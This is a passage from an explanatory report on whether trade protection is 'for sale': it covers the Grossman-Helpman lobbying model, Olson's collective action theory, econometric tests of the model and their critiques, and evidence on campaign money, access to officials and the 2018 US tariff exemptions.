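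When only the hat owners have a lobby, the policy of expensive hats and cheap shoes is worth $500 million to them and costs the country as a whole $200 million. The hat lobby has no rival, so it only has to make the minister as well off as under free trade. It pays $200 million and keeps the other $300 million. If *a* were higher, the lobby would have to pay more for the same policy, and it would settle for a smaller tariff.

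When both groups have lobbies, *I* and α_L are both 1, and the formula gives free trade again, but each lobby now pays $300 million for it. If the shoe lobby stopped paying, the minister could switch to the policy the hat lobby wants. The hat lobby would pay $500 million more for that policy than for free trade, and the harm to the public would be $200 million, so the minister would gain $300 million by switching. The shoe lobby has to pay that much to prevent the switch, and the hat lobby has to pay the same amount for the same reason. Both groups get the trade policy they would have had if neither had organised, but each is $300 million poorer. Neither can safely quit, because a group that disbanded its lobby alone would lose $700 million instead.

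When every industry has a lobby, free trade still depends on every citizen belonging to one. If half the population owned no specific capital, *I* would be 1 for every industry but α_L would be 0.5. Every import-competing industry would then get a tariff, partly at the expense of people who own only their labour.

The tariff predictions don't depend on the details of the auction. Goldberg and Maggi get the same formula by assuming that the government and all the lobbies bargain together and choose the policy best for them jointly. The contributions do depend on the details, and they conclude that the model makes no simple prediction about contributions. Small contributions are therefore weak evidence that lobbying has little effect. In the table, the hat lobby pays less when it gets its way than when it gets nothing.

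### Why lobbies might want clumsy policies

A tariff is a wasteful way to give money to shoe manufacturers. The government could instead pay them a subsidy for each pair they make, which would raise their income without raising the price in the shops. *Efficient Choice Among Domestic and Trade Policies in the Grossman-Helpman Interest-Group Model* adds this option to the model. In a small country, the government then stops using tariffs, and organised producers receive more per unit than under tariffs, because each extra dollar for them does less harm to everyone else. Rodrik (1994) objected that models of trade politics generally don't explain why governments use trade policy when they have more direct ways to transfer income.

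Grossman and Helpman suggest that lobbies may prefer the wasteful method. In the hats and shoes example, suppose imports of both goods fell by 4 million for every extra dollar instead of 2 million. A tariff would then waste more for every dollar it gave to the factory owners. If one lobby stopped paying, the minister would favour the other with only a $5 tariff and a $5 subsidy, and would gain $150 million instead of $300 million, so each lobby could keep free trade by paying half as much.

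At the other extreme, the government can move cash between groups with no waste, which leaves competing lobbies with no bargaining power. Dixit and colleagues suggest that organised groups might therefore all support a constitutional rule that restricts the government to inefficient policies. This would make the economy poorer, but the lobbies might keep enough of what remained to end up better off.

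This could explain tariffs, but only under certain conditions. The lobbies must face serious rivals, because a lone lobby wants the most efficient method available. In the example with more responsive imports, a lone hat lobby's profit falls from $300 million to $150 million. The lobbies must also agree on the rule before they start bidding, and then resist asking for exceptions. Gary Becker's older model of competition between pressure groups implied the opposite, that lobbies would unanimously favour efficient methods because they could get the same results with less effort.

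### Who gets organised in the first place?

So far this report has assumed a list of lobbies, although almost everything depends on which groups are on it. Explanations of the list usually start with the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people in a large group will not voluntarily act on a shared interest even if all of them would gain. In a later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), he gives the example of a farmer whose crop would sell for more with a tariff. The farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the farm organisation, and his dues alone are very unlikely to decide whether the tariff passes. So he has good reason to keep his money and hope that other farmers pay.

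Free riding is less of a problem in small groups. If an industry consists of two equal firms, each gets half the benefit of any lobbying it pays for, which may be enough to make it worthwhile. With ten equal firms, each gets a tenth, and with a million equal members, each gets a millionth. Two firms can also monitor each other and bargain. When members differ in size, the largest may pay for most of the lobbying while the others benefit without paying their share, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small.

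Olson thought this explained why business had so many lobbies. In an index of American lobbying organisations from the late 1940s, 825 out of 1,247 represented business. A survey of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry found that 153 had fewer than 20 members. He also noted that single industries often obtained tariffs and tax loopholes, but business as a whole, a very large group, had failed to stop the growth of social welfare programmes and progressive taxes.

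Large groups can organise if they offer members a benefit that outsiders can't have, which Olson calls a selective incentive. The American Medical Association helped its members defend themselves against malpractice suits and published journals they needed, and its political power was a by-product of these services. Unions could make membership a condition of employment. Consumers have no similar incentive, and Olson knew of no major country where most of them belonged to an organisation that worked mainly for them.

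The evidence doesn't fit Olson's theory neatly. Oljemark reports mixed results from studies of whether industries with a few large firms get more protection. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* describes laboratory experiments with groups of up to 100 people, in which large groups provided a shared benefit even though each person's contribution made almost no difference. This counts against the idea that cooperation must collapse as groups grow, though a laboratory group of 100 is very different from millions of shoppers.

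*Endogenous Lobby Formation and Endogenous Protection* (Mitra, 1999) extends the protection-for-sale model by letting industries decide whether to form a lobby. In the model, industries are more likely to organise if they have more capital, fewer owners, less geographical spread and customers who are less sensitive to price. Fewer owners and less spread fit Olson's account, while more capital and less sensitive customers make protection more valuable. Greater inequality in asset ownership leads to more lobbies and, in most cases, more protection for each organised industry.

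Mitra also found that, under certain conditions, free trade can result both when the government cares a great deal about the public and when it is very keen on contributions. The hat and shoe example suggests why. Suppose a lobby costs the hat owners $50 million to set up and the shoe owners, who are more scattered, $200 million. If *a* is 49, even a lone lobby would gain only about $9 million, so nobody organises and trade is free. If *a* is 5, the hat owners would gain about $82 million from a lobby, so they form one. The shoe owners would then gain about $89 million from forming their own, which is less than it would cost, so they don't, and the hat owners get a tariff of about $2.70. If *a* is 1, both groups form lobbies because staying unorganised is too dangerous, and the lobbies cancel each other out, so trade is free again.

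Low tariffs alone don't show that a government cares about the public. They could also mean that its favours are so obviously for sale that everyone has had to hire a lobbyist.

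## Do tariffs and trade barriers follow the model?

Trade barriers in several countries roughly fit the protection-for-sale formula. But the estimates imply that governments have almost no interest in campaign money and that nearly everyone belongs to a lobby. Critics have shown that a much simpler model without payments could produce the same results.

### Turning the formula into a test

The formula implies that protection rises with *z*/*e*, the ratio of output to imports divided by the import elasticity, among industries that have a lobby, and falls with it among the rest. Economists therefore estimate two numbers, γ and δ, in the equation

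t/(1 + t) = γ × (z/e) + δ × I × (z/e) + error

where *I* is again 1 for an organised industry and 0 for any other. The slope is γ for unorganised industries and γ + δ for organised ones, so the model requires a negative γ, a positive δ and a positive sum. The two numbers also yield quantities that nobody can observe directly. The share of people in lobbies, α_L, equals −γ/δ, and *a* + α_L equals 1/δ.

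Goldberg and Maggi estimated a version of this equation for 107 American manufacturing industries in 1983. They didn't use tariffs to measure protection because the United States negotiates its tariffs with other countries, while the model describes a government that sets its policy alone. Grossman and Helpman have a separate model of negotiated tariffs, but testing it would have required data on lobbying in the rest of the world. American tariffs were also low by then, at about 5 percent on average, and varied little between industries.

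Goldberg and Maggi instead used non-tariff barriers, such as quotas, anti-dumping duties (extra charges on imports that a government judges to be unfairly cheap) and voluntary export restraints, under which a foreign country agrees to limit its own sales. They had no reliable figures for the tariff each barrier was equivalent to, so they used coverage ratios, the share of an industry's imports to which some non-tariff barrier applies. If barriers apply to products that make up 30 percent of furniture imports, the ratio for furniture is 0.3, however weak or strict those barriers are. The average ratio in 1983 was 0.13, and 39 percent of the industries had a ratio of zero.

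The coverage ratio can be a badly wrong measure of protection. Goldberg had earlier estimated that the limits on Japanese cars were equivalent to a tariff of about 60 percent, yet the coverage ratio for cars was 7 percent. Goldberg and Maggi argue that their test mostly depends on the ratios ranking industries in the right order. They cite the economist Daniel Trefler, who computed coverage ratios for tariffs and found a correlation of 0.78 with the tariffs themselves. The signs of their estimates also stayed the same when they assumed that true protection was two or three times the coverage ratio, and when they included only barriers that work through prices.

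Deciding which industries were organised was harder. In the model, an industry that contributes is organised, but in the data every industry had contributed through political action committees. Goldberg and Maggi reasoned that firms also give money for reasons unrelated to trade, so they counted an industry as organised only if its contributions for the 1981–2 elections passed a threshold. They set the threshold where few industries fell just above or below it. Most machinery, chemicals and transport equipment counted as organised, while toys, newspapers, cement and footwear did not.

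### What the first tests found

Goldberg and Maggi estimated γ at −0.0093 and δ at 0.0106. Both have the predicted sign and are statistically significant. Their sum is positive but too small to distinguish from zero. The estimates are therefore good evidence that protection falls as output rises relative to imports in unorganised industries, but only weak evidence that it rises in organised ones.

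This helped to explain why researchers had repeatedly found that industries facing more imports get more protection, which had seemed to contradict the model. Goldberg and Maggi found the same when they ignored the interaction between imports and lobbying. When they allowed for it, the pattern held only for the unorganised industries, where the model predicts it.

According to the model, nothing else about an industry should affect its level of protection. Goldberg and Maggi added variables common in earlier studies, including unionisation, market concentration and recent changes in imports, and none significantly improved the fit. Employment and unemployment came closest. They were surprised that such a simple model did this well, since strict versions of trade theories usually fail these tests badly. But the model's own variables don't improve the fit much either. Goldberg and Maggi describe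 the improvement over an equation with only a constant as significant, but their figures fall just short of the usual 5 percent threshold on the standard likelihood-ratio test.

Kishore Gawande and Usree Bandyopadhyay (2000) also found the predicted signs, using finer data on 242 American industries. They sorted the industries differently: they estimated how each group of industries' political spending varied with imports from five trading partners, and counted an industry as organised if its spending rose with imports from at least one of them. They reasoned that an industry whose giving responds to imports is probably giving because of trade.

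*Is Protection Really for Sale?* (Imai, Katayama and Krishna, 2008) lists these results alongside two from other countries. Mitra, Thomakos and Ulubasoglu (2002) studied Turkey, and McCalman (2004) studied Australia, counting industries as organised if they had filed an inquiry with the Tariff Board. All the signs were again as predicted. The table's last column uses Oljemark's reading of *a* to show how much a dollar of campaign money is worth to the politician if a dollar in the public's hands is worth $1.

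| | Country | Welfare weight *a* | Share of people in lobbies | Value of a campaign dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg and Maggi | United States | 70 | 88% | $1.014 |
| Gawande and Bandyopadhyay | United States | 3,175 | 98% | $1.0003 |
| Mitra and colleagues | Turkey | 85 | 68% | $1.012 |
| McCalman | Australia | 41 | 88% | $1.024 |

Goldberg and Maggi express the same result as two weights that add up to one, about 0.98 for welfare and 0.02 for contributions. Their 99 percent confidence interval for the weight on contributions excludes zero, the value for a government that cares only about welfare.

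### A government that hardly wants the money

Goldberg and Maggi explain the high welfare weight by the United States' fairly open trade. In the model, only a government that puts a lot of weight on public welfare would keep barriers so low when lobbies offer it money to raise them. With a welfare weight *a* of 70 and 88 percent of people in lobbies, an organised industry with a *z*/*e* of 1 would get a tariff of less than 0.2 percent.

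Such a government would also be very expensive to influence. In a menu auction, the government can always refuse every offer and choose free trade, so the lobbies together must pay at least *a* times the harm that protection does to general welfare. If *a* is 70, protection that costs the country $1 million would require at least $70 million in contributions. The limits on Japanese cars alone must have cost Americans far more than $1 million. Yet, as Imai and colleagues note, real contributions are small compared with their effects on profits and welfare. The model should therefore lead us to expect a government that puts a fairly high weight on money.

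Lobbies may have given politicians things other than recorded contributions. But Imai and colleagues also point out a more basic problem with the standard method, which never uses the amounts contributed. Goldberg and Maggi used contributions only to sort industries into two groups, then calculated *a* from the slopes. Because *a* + α_L equals 1/δ, a small δ means a large *a*, whatever the lobbies paid.

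Kee, Olarreaga and Silva (2005) did use the contribution amounts, and they got a very different answer. They studied foreign lobbying for duty-free access to the American market and compared the lobbies' contributions with the lost tariff revenue, which is the cost to the United States in their model. Imai and colleagues report that this comparison suggests the government values contributions five times as much as welfare, which would put *a* at 0.2. The setting is unusual because the lobbies are foreign and the favour is a tariff cut. Even so, it is hard to believe that the same government has a welfare weight of 0.2 in one kind of trade policy and 70 or 3,175 in another.

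The estimated share of people in lobbies is also hard to believe. In the model, lobby members own the specific capital of organised industries, so 88 percent would mean that seven out of eight Americans owned part of an industry with a trade lobby. This figure also comes from the slopes. When the slope for organised industries is close to zero, γ and δ are almost the same size, so their ratio is close to one. Goldberg and Maggi's estimate is also imprecise. In one version, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 41 percent to an impossible 126 percent.

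A third puzzle is that unorganised industries give money, although in the model they can't, and many of them receive protection where the model predicts import subsidies. Coverage ratios can't fall below zero, so they could never show an import subsidy, but that doesn't explain why some unorganised industries are protected. In the estimated equation, only the error term can account for that protection.

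One response is to treat every industry as organised, since they all contribute. Mitra and colleagues did this in a later 2006 paper and got lower, more plausible welfare weights. But if every industry has a lobby, protection should rise with *z*/*e* in all of them, and both American studies found a group of industries in which it clearly falls.

### Were the right industries counted as organised?

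Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2013), in *A Quantile-based Test of Protection for Sale Model*, argue that both ways of sorting American industries conflict with the model they were meant to test. An organised industry that faces heavy imports gets only a small tariff under the model's formula, so it has little to pay for. In their numerical example with 200 organised industries of equal output, contributions ranged from almost nothing to 40 units, depending only on *z*/*e*. A contribution threshold would wrongly classify the industries that paid little as unorganised.

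Gawande and Bandyopadhyay's rule may be worse, because it classifies industries as organised when their giving rises with imports. Imai and colleagues prove that the model implies the opposite for organised industries under certain conditions, including a high welfare weight and lobbies that each represent a small share of the population. If they are right, the rule would tend to label organised industries as unorganised and vice versa. Swapping the labels also swaps the slopes, so the same estimates would then contradict the model.

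Researchers usually deal with a badly measured variable by finding an instrument, which is another variable related to the one of interest but not to the error. Imai and colleagues show that this doesn't work here because the mistakes in sorting depend on *z*/*e* itself, so anything related to *z*/*e* will also be related to the mistakes.

Imai and colleagues also built an artificial data set to show how a threshold can create false support for the model. In it, protection falls with *z*/*e* in both organised and unorganised industries, which the model rules out, and organised industries have more protection at every level of *z*/*e*. They set each industry's contribution equal to its protection and used a contribution threshold to classify industries, which misclassified about half of the organised ones. The standard regression then gave all the signs the model predicts, with very high statistical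 significance. Real contributions don't match protection so neatly, so this shows only that the error is possible, not that Goldberg and Maggi made it.

The next test did not require labelling industries as organised or unorganised. If the model is right, the most protected industries at any given *z*/*e* are probably the organised ones. Protection among the most protected industries should therefore rise as *z*/*e* increases.

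Imai and colleagues ran this test on Gawande and Bandyopadhyay's 242 industries, using quantile regression, which fits a line through a chosen percentile of the data instead of the average. They tried five versions, with different controls and corrections. The line slopes downwards in all five versions at the 90th percentile, but upwards in two of them at the 95th. None of these slopes is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the test neither supports nor refutes the model.

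Imai and colleagues admit that 242 industries may be too few for this method. The method could also mislead if protection varied much more among unorganised industries for unrelated reasons, because the most protected industries might then be unorganised. They couldn't rerun Goldberg and Maggi's study because the original data had been lost. A reconstruction with 104 industries also didn't support the model, though they warn against reading much into such a small sample.

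### Could the test have failed?

Goldberg and Maggi wrote, "Strictly speaking we do not test the G-H [Grossman-Helpman] model," because they had no well-specified alternative to compare it with. *Protection for sale or surge protection?* (Imai, Katayama and Krishna, 2009) supplied one, with no contributions or auction, in which an industry gets a quota if it is organised and its imports pass a certain level.

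They simulated this economy with settings that roughly matched the American data, then ran the standard regression on the results. The estimates were close to those of Goldberg and Maggi and of Gawande and Bandyopadhyay. Protection falls with *z* overall because the industries that reach the trigger have heavy imports. It is higher in organised industries because only they can get a quota. An economist who ran the usual test on this economy would conclude that protection was for sale and calculate the government's welfare weight, even though nobody had offered the government anything.

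An organized industry can have an advantage in getting protection from imports even if it never gives politicians money. American law lets an industry ask for duties on imports that it says are priced unfairly, and international rules allow temporary protection against a surge in imports. The industry usually has to make the request and show that it has been harmed, which takes money and coordination, so a working trade association helps. According to Imai and colleagues, Bown and Crowley found that American anti-dumping tariffs between 1997 and 2006 rose when imports from a country increased, and that political variables explained little.

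A result from Europe raises the same suspicion. Belloc (2007) counted industries as organised if they took part in European Commission meetings on tariff policy, and found that EU tariffs fit the model. But Imai and colleagues note that campaign contributions are prohibited there. The payments may have been hidden or taken another form. If not, the formula fits where its mechanism doesn't exist, so a good fit elsewhere is weak evidence for that mechanism.

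Eicher and Osang (2002) tested the protection-for-sale model against an older approach, in which protection depends directly on how much lobbying there is for and against it, and found more support for protection for sale. Imai and colleagues don't think this settles much, because only the older approach's tariff equation restricts how tariffs relate to contributions. Protection for sale also makes demanding predictions about contributions, but in a part of the theory that the comparison left out.

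### Why would an unorganised industry get protection?

Goldberg and Maggi assumed that unorganised industries give money to influence domestic policy. Ederington and Minier (2008), in *Reconsidering the empirical evidence on the Grossman-Helpman model of endogenous protection*, object that this assumption undermines the formula. If firms can lobby for domestic policies, the government must be able to set them, but the formula assumes it can set only trade policy. In this model, a government that can subsidise production directly would not use tariffs, so there would be no pattern of tariffs to test.

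For tariffs to return to the model, the government needs a reason to use them instead of subsidies. Ederington and Minier try assuming that subsidies cost more to administer. The government then compares that cost with the extra cost of a tariff, which is that shoppers pay more. The size of the tariff now depends on how much people buy and how sensitive they are to price. Import penetration and the import elasticity, on which the whole test was built, no longer matter.

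Their second objection is about the error term. Researchers assume that unorganised industries get protection for other political reasons, such as having factories in important districts, and they add those reasons to the end of the tariff equation. Ederington and Minier instead add them to the government's goals and solve the model again:

t/(1 + t) = [(I − α_L + g)/(a + α_L)] × (z/e)

Here *g* is the extra political benefit from protecting an industry, per unit of its output. If *g* is larger than α_L, even an unorganised industry gets a tariff. But the government still dislikes waste, so it protects such industries more when protection does less damage, which is when *z*/*e* is high. So protection should rise with *z*/*e* among all industries that receive it.

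The American data show the reverse for unorganised industries. This was the clearest result in Goldberg and Maggi's study, and they counted it in the model's favour. Ederington and Minier count it against the model, because it means these industries get the most protection where protection is most wasteful. Their argument assumes that the benefit *g* is the same per unit of output. If protecting a large industry brought the government no more extra benefit than protecting a small one, greater output could still go with less protection, as the original test assumed.

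### Repairs to the model

Some economists have responded to these puzzles by changing the model. *Firm Heterogeneity and Lobby Participation* (Bombardini, 2008) lets individual firms decide whether to contribute, instead of assuming that an industry either has a lobby or doesn't. Each firm has to pay a fixed cost before it can contribute, perhaps to hire a lobbyist or to find out who sits on which committee. A large firm gains more from a tariff because it sells more, so only large firms find it worthwhile to contribute.

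The share of an industry's output that comes from contributing firms replaces *I* in the formula. Suppose *a* and *z*/*e* are both 1 and half the population is in lobbies. If contributing firms make all of an industry's output, it gets a tariff of 50 percent, as before. If they make 80 percent, the tariff is 25 percent, and if they make half, there is no tariff. This would help explain why every industry contributes, since a few large firms can do so even if most of the industry is unorganised. But the model still predicts an import subsidy when the share is below half.

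Bombardini matched firms' contributions, from Federal Election Commission records, with data on the firms. Larger firms were more likely to contribute and gave more. Industries with a wider spread of firm sizes got more protection, which the original model can't explain. Bombardini's version of the model accounted for more of the differences in protection between industries. This fits Olson's view that a group's largest members do most of the work that benefits the whole group.

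Another weakness of the original model is that it makes governments at least as keen to subsidise exports as to tax imports, when real governments mostly tax imports. In *Costly Revenue-Raising and the Case for Favoring Import-Competing Industries*, Matschke (2005) suggests that they do so because they need the revenue. Other taxes are costly to collect, so the public gives up more than a dollar for each dollar the government can spend. A tariff raises money without that extra cost, while a subsidy has to be funded from those other taxes.

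If raising a dollar costs the public *c* dollars, then even a government that ignored lobbies would set a tariff equal to (*c* − 1)/(*c* × *e*) of the shop price. With made-up values of $1.10 for *c* and 1.5 for *e*, the tariff is about 6 percent. Lobbying then moves it up or down. With Goldberg and Maggi's estimates for *a* and α_L, an unorganised industry whose output is one and a half times its imports would get a tariff of about 5 percent. In the original model, the same industry would face an import subsidy of about 1 percent.

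Matschke tested this version on American tariffs from 1983 in 194 industries, because many non-tariff barriers raise no revenue. She also distrusted coverage ratios, which treat a minor technical standard and a complete import ban alike. Tariffs result from international negotiations, but she points out that negotiators often cut them all by the same percentage, which leaves the differences between industries in place. She found that the model explained tariffs very well with the cost of revenue included and poorly without it. This is a little surprising, because the revenue motive seems more natural for a poor country that depends on customs revenue than for the United States in 1983.

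The original model also leaves out important opponents of protection. In the steel example, carmakers lobbied for cheap steel because they used it. The estimated formula has no such lobby, because only shoppers buy the protected goods in it. Gawande and Pravin Krishna have extended the model to include producers who buy from one another and, in other work, foreign lobbies. Leaving out producers like the carmakers could greatly distort the estimate of the welfare weight, *a*. If carmakers keep steel barriers low, an economist who omits them will attribute the low barriers to the government's concern for the public and overestimate *a*.

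### What a harder test would need

All the main tests compare industries with one another. The American evidence suggests that politically active industries are protected in a different pattern from other industries, though disputes over sorting leave this uncertain. Even if the difference is real, these comparisons can't show that money caused it. A barrier in force in 1983 may have been much older than the 1981–2 contributions that researchers used to decide which industries were organised.

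Imai and colleagues propose a test that the model could more easily fail. An economist would first use the formula to work out which tariffs the government would choose if one lobby stopped paying. That lobby's predicted contribution equals the harm its participation does to the government and the other lobbies. The economist would repeat this for every lobby and compare the predicted payments with the real ones. The surge story predicts no payments at all, so this test would distinguish the two explanations.

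This would also tie *a* to what politicians actually received. Until then, the published welfare weights are a poor guide to how much any decision-maker cares about the public, because they range from 0.2 to more than 3,000 for the United States alone.

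## Does money buy the decision, or access and a hearing?

Campaign money can get donors a meeting with senior officials. In one large tariff programme, firms that had given to the party in power also got more favourable decisions. But firms have also changed trade policy without paying politicians, which the menu auction model doesn't explain.

### Four explanations for the same cheque

Suppose a steelmaker gives $5,000 to a senator's campaign, and the senator later votes for a steel tariff. In a menu auction, the money is a payment for the vote. But perhaps it only got the steelmaker half an hour of the senator's time. Perhaps a lobbyist's figures on local steel jobs changed her mind, and the donation made no difference. Or she may have favoured tariffs all along, and the steelmaker wanted to keep her in office. In each case, an economist could find that senators who receive more steel money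 vote for steel tariffs more often.

The explanations do differ in some of their predictions.

| Explanation | What the money does | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for decisions | Rewards the politician for deciding the donor's way | Decisions follow the money whatever the merits of the case, and a firm that gets nothing pays nothing |
| Payment for access | Gets the donor a hearing | Donors get more and better meetings, but can still lose the argument |
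| Information | Pays for lobbyists and evidence, or shows how much a firm has at stake | A firm can change a decision without giving a politician anything |
| Support for allies | Helps a politician who already agrees to win | A politician's votes stay the same when the donations change |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and access can lead to influence. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* argues that a meeting has little value in itself but lets a group influence how legislators draft a bill and amend it in committee. The group may already have what it wanted by the time of a public vote.

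### Why is there so little money in politics?

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why American campaigns cost only about $200 million when the government decisions supposedly for sale were worth hundreds of billions. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder found the same gap thirty years later in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Defence firms and people associated with them gave about $13 million in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. Dairy producers gave $1.3 million that year, and a 2002 law gave them price supports worth almost $1 billion.

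Legal limits don't explain this. Only 4 percent of political action committees' contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the $10,000 maximum, and the average was $1,700. If the returns were so high, more companies should also have formed these committees, but 40 percent of the 500 largest American companies had none.

The sugar industry shows how badly these amounts fit the protection-for-sale model. It gave $192,000 in 1985, and one estimate suggests its subsidy would have lost a House vote that year without the money. The subsidy was worth over $5 billion to the industry over five years. If the subsidy wasted only a tenth of that, or $500 million, the welfare weight *a* could be no more than about 0.0004 for $192,000 to make up for the harm. Counting five years of similar gifts would raise the limit only to about 0.002. If *a* were 70, as Goldberg and Maggi estimate, the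 industry would have had to pay $35 billion, seven times what the subsidy was worth to it.

Influence can also be cheap for other reasons. Dahm, Dur and Glazer (2012), in *How a firm can induce legislators to adopt a bad policy*, describe a scheme from earlier work by Ernesto Dal Bó. A firm promises to pay each legislator who votes for its policy, but only if that legislator's vote decides the result. If a large majority votes yes, no single vote is decisive, so the firm owes nothing. A legislator who expects this majority can't stop the policy by voting no, so has no reason to refuse the offer.

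Dahm and colleagues show that a firm may not need to promise money. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a tariff would cost every district $10 million, and that the firm is about to build a factory worth $8 million to whichever district gets it. A legislator who expects the tariff to pass anyway will vote yes to improve the district's chances of getting the factory. If most legislators reason this way, every district pays for the tariff and only one gets the factory. The firm doesn't have to promise the factory in return for votes, because it already wanted to build in a district that would welcome it. Lawrence O'Brien, a former aide to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled the National Football League using the location of future teams in a similar way when it wanted help from Congress.

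Low spending therefore can't rule out the sale of decisions. More direct evidence, from votes, mostly suggests that donors support their allies. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In about three quarters of the estimates, money had no statistically significant effect or appeared to reduce support for the donor's position.

They also ran their own analysis of House members from 1978 to 1994, using scores from 0 to 100 for how often each member voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. An extra $60,000 from corporate committees was associated with a rise of at most 2 points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised the score by more than 30. When they compared the same member at different times, the effect of contributions disappeared.

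This doesn't settle whether money buys votes, because donors choose whom to pay. If they give mostly to wavering legislators and the money wins those legislators over, the recipients may vote with donors no more often than other legislators do. Some studies do find an effect. Thomas Stratmann estimated that an extra $10,000 from banks made a House member about eight percentage points more likely to vote as the banks wanted.

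Ansolabehere and colleagues think most donors aren't trying to buy anything. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion that candidates and parties raised for the 2000 elections, and the average donor gave about $115. They compare such donations to giving to charity or public radio. Senior executives at 12 large corporations gave about 0.05 percent of their pay to politics, close to the 0.04 percent of national income that went to campaigns. Spending on elections for state governor rose with personal income, and state government spending had no separate effect.

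Small donors also weaken the bargaining position of interest groups. Individuals, who had no policy to buy, supplied 48 percent of campaign funds in safe House seats and 60 percent in close races, where candidates needed more money. But this explains individuals' behaviour better than corporations' behaviour. In 1997 and 1998, interest groups spent about $3 billion on lobbying and only $300 million on contributions through their committees, which suggests that they cared a good deal about being heard.

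### Do donors get better meetings?

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested this with an experiment on 191 congressional offices. CREDO Action, a liberal organisation that wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical, emailed each office to ask for a meeting with about a dozen of the group's local members. All these members had given money to political campaigns, but only the emails to a randomly chosen third of the offices called them donors. The rest called them constituents.

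| | Emails that said "donors" | Emails that said "constituents" |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting with the representative or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Meeting with any senior official, including those above | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Any meeting | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Donors were no more likely to get a meeting, but they met more important people. Because the organisation chose the wording at random, the difference can't come from donors giving to politicians who already agreed with them. The numbers are small (12.5 percent is eight offices and 2.4 percent is three), but Kalla and Broockman calculate that chance alone would produce such a gap less than 1 percent of the time.

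The emails didn't name the campaigns the members had supported, or offer anything in return for a meeting. An office might have hoped for a future donation, thought that donors knew more about the issue, or concluded that the organisation cared more about the bill than other groups did. The result supports the access account but doesn't show which of these reasons applied.

The study also provides little evidence about decisions. Only nine representatives added their names to the bill during the study, in equal proportions across the two groups, and the House never voted on it.

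In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez report an experiment with public-records requests to local governments in five states, which found no sign that donors got better access. Local governments have a legal duty to handle such requests, but a member of Congress can refuse a meeting for any reason. Money may matter more where officials have more discretion, but the two settings differ in too many other ways to be sure.

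### Can a firm win without paying?

The American system for suspending tariffs offers an unusually good test, because it records objections even from firms that spend no money to influence the decision. An importer asks a member of Congress to sponsor a bill that would lift the tariff on one product for two or three years. Michelin, for instance, wanted to stop paying a tariff on presses for making large off-road tyres. The US International Trade Commission then asks domestic firms whether they make something similar and whether they object. Committees put the bills they accept into a single package, which Congress normally passes by unanimous consent.

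Ludema, Mayda and Mishra studied more than 1,400 of these bills from 1999 to 2006 in *Protection for Free?* (2013), a working paper that later became *Information and Legislative Bargaining* (2018). Of the bills that no firm objected to, 90 percent succeeded. The success rate was 26 percent when a firm objected but didn't lobby, and 10 percent when an objector lobbied. After allowing for other differences between bills, they found that each objector that spent nothing on lobbying reduced the chance of success by 19 percentage points, and that lobbying by an objector reduced it by about another 24 points.

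In the protection-for-sale model, an objection from a firm that spends nothing should not help save a tariff. Ludema and colleagues instead combine information and money in one model. Firms know how much they would lose if Congress lifted a tariff, but legislators don't. Replying to the survey takes some effort, so a firm that replies probably has something to lose, and a firm that lobbies probably has more to lose because lobbying costs more. Legislators then bargain over the bill, and the sponsor may have to offer favours to colleagues whose local firms object.

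In this model, an expensive lobbying campaign can change a politician's decision even if every dollar goes to the lobbyist, because the expense itself is persuasive. This makes the effect of lobbying hard to interpret, and Ludema and colleagues get similar predictions when they assume that politicians also value the money itself. The objections that cost almost nothing are much better evidence that lobbying works by conveying information.

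To check whether firms had objected only to bills that were already likely to fail, Ludema and colleagues used differences in firms' reasons to object that had little to do with the bill itself. For example, a firm with its own suspension bill before Congress might keep quiet for fear of retaliation. The estimated effect of objections was stronger in this analysis. Still, unanimous consent gives every objector's representative a potential veto, so an objection that costs little money probably counts for less in most other decisions.

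### Who escaped the 2018 tariffs?

Starting in 2018, the first Trump administration put tariffs on most imports from China and let companies apply for exemptions for individual products. The Office of the US Trade Representative decided the applications without a vote in Congress. It was supposed to consider whether the tariff would do serious harm in the United States, whether the product was available outside China, and whether the product was important to China's industrial plans.

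Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, examined 7,015 applications from publicly traded companies, of which the office approved 14.6 percent. They measured each company's political spending in the 2016 election cycle relative to its assets. An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much companies differ) in this ratio changed the chance of approval as follows.

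| Political spending | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Contributions to Republicans | +3.94 percentage points |
| Contributions to Democrats | −3.40 percentage points |
| Lobbying | +2.15 percentage points |

The results for contributions held up in comparisons of companies within the same state and industry, but the effect of lobbying was no longer statistically significant in most of those tests. Without any political spending, the office would have approved an estimated 928 of the applications instead of 1,022. The net difference of 94 understates the distortion because it subtracts the approvals that companies lost by supporting Democrats.

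These effects are large for the money involved. For a company with $9 billion in assets, roughly the median in the sample, one standard deviation of Republican contributions is about $54,000. An approval raised the median company's stock market value by about $51 million, so a 4-percentage-point higher chance of approval was worth about $2 million per application. Tullock's puzzle of why companies give so little relative to what they could gain appears here too. Fotak and colleagues suggest that companies may limit their contributions because the other party might win and punish them.

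The penalty for supporting Democrats is hard to explain by information alone, because Democratic donors presumably knew as much about their own supply chains as Republican donors did. Fotak and colleagues conclude that companies and politicians were trading favours. In contrast, Nolan McCarty and Lawrence Rothenberg had earlier found that members of Congress didn't punish groups that had failed to support them. The penalty also suggests a way to enforce the informal promises that a menu auction needs, since companies may keep paying if they expect punishment for disloyalty.

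But the payments don't look like bids in a menu auction. Companies made them before the tariffs existed, and investors hadn't expected the tariffs, since share prices fell when the government announced them. A company couldn't have offered money in 2016 for an exemption from a tariff that nobody foresaw. The contributions may have bought general goodwill, or officials may have used them to identify friends they would have favoured anyway.

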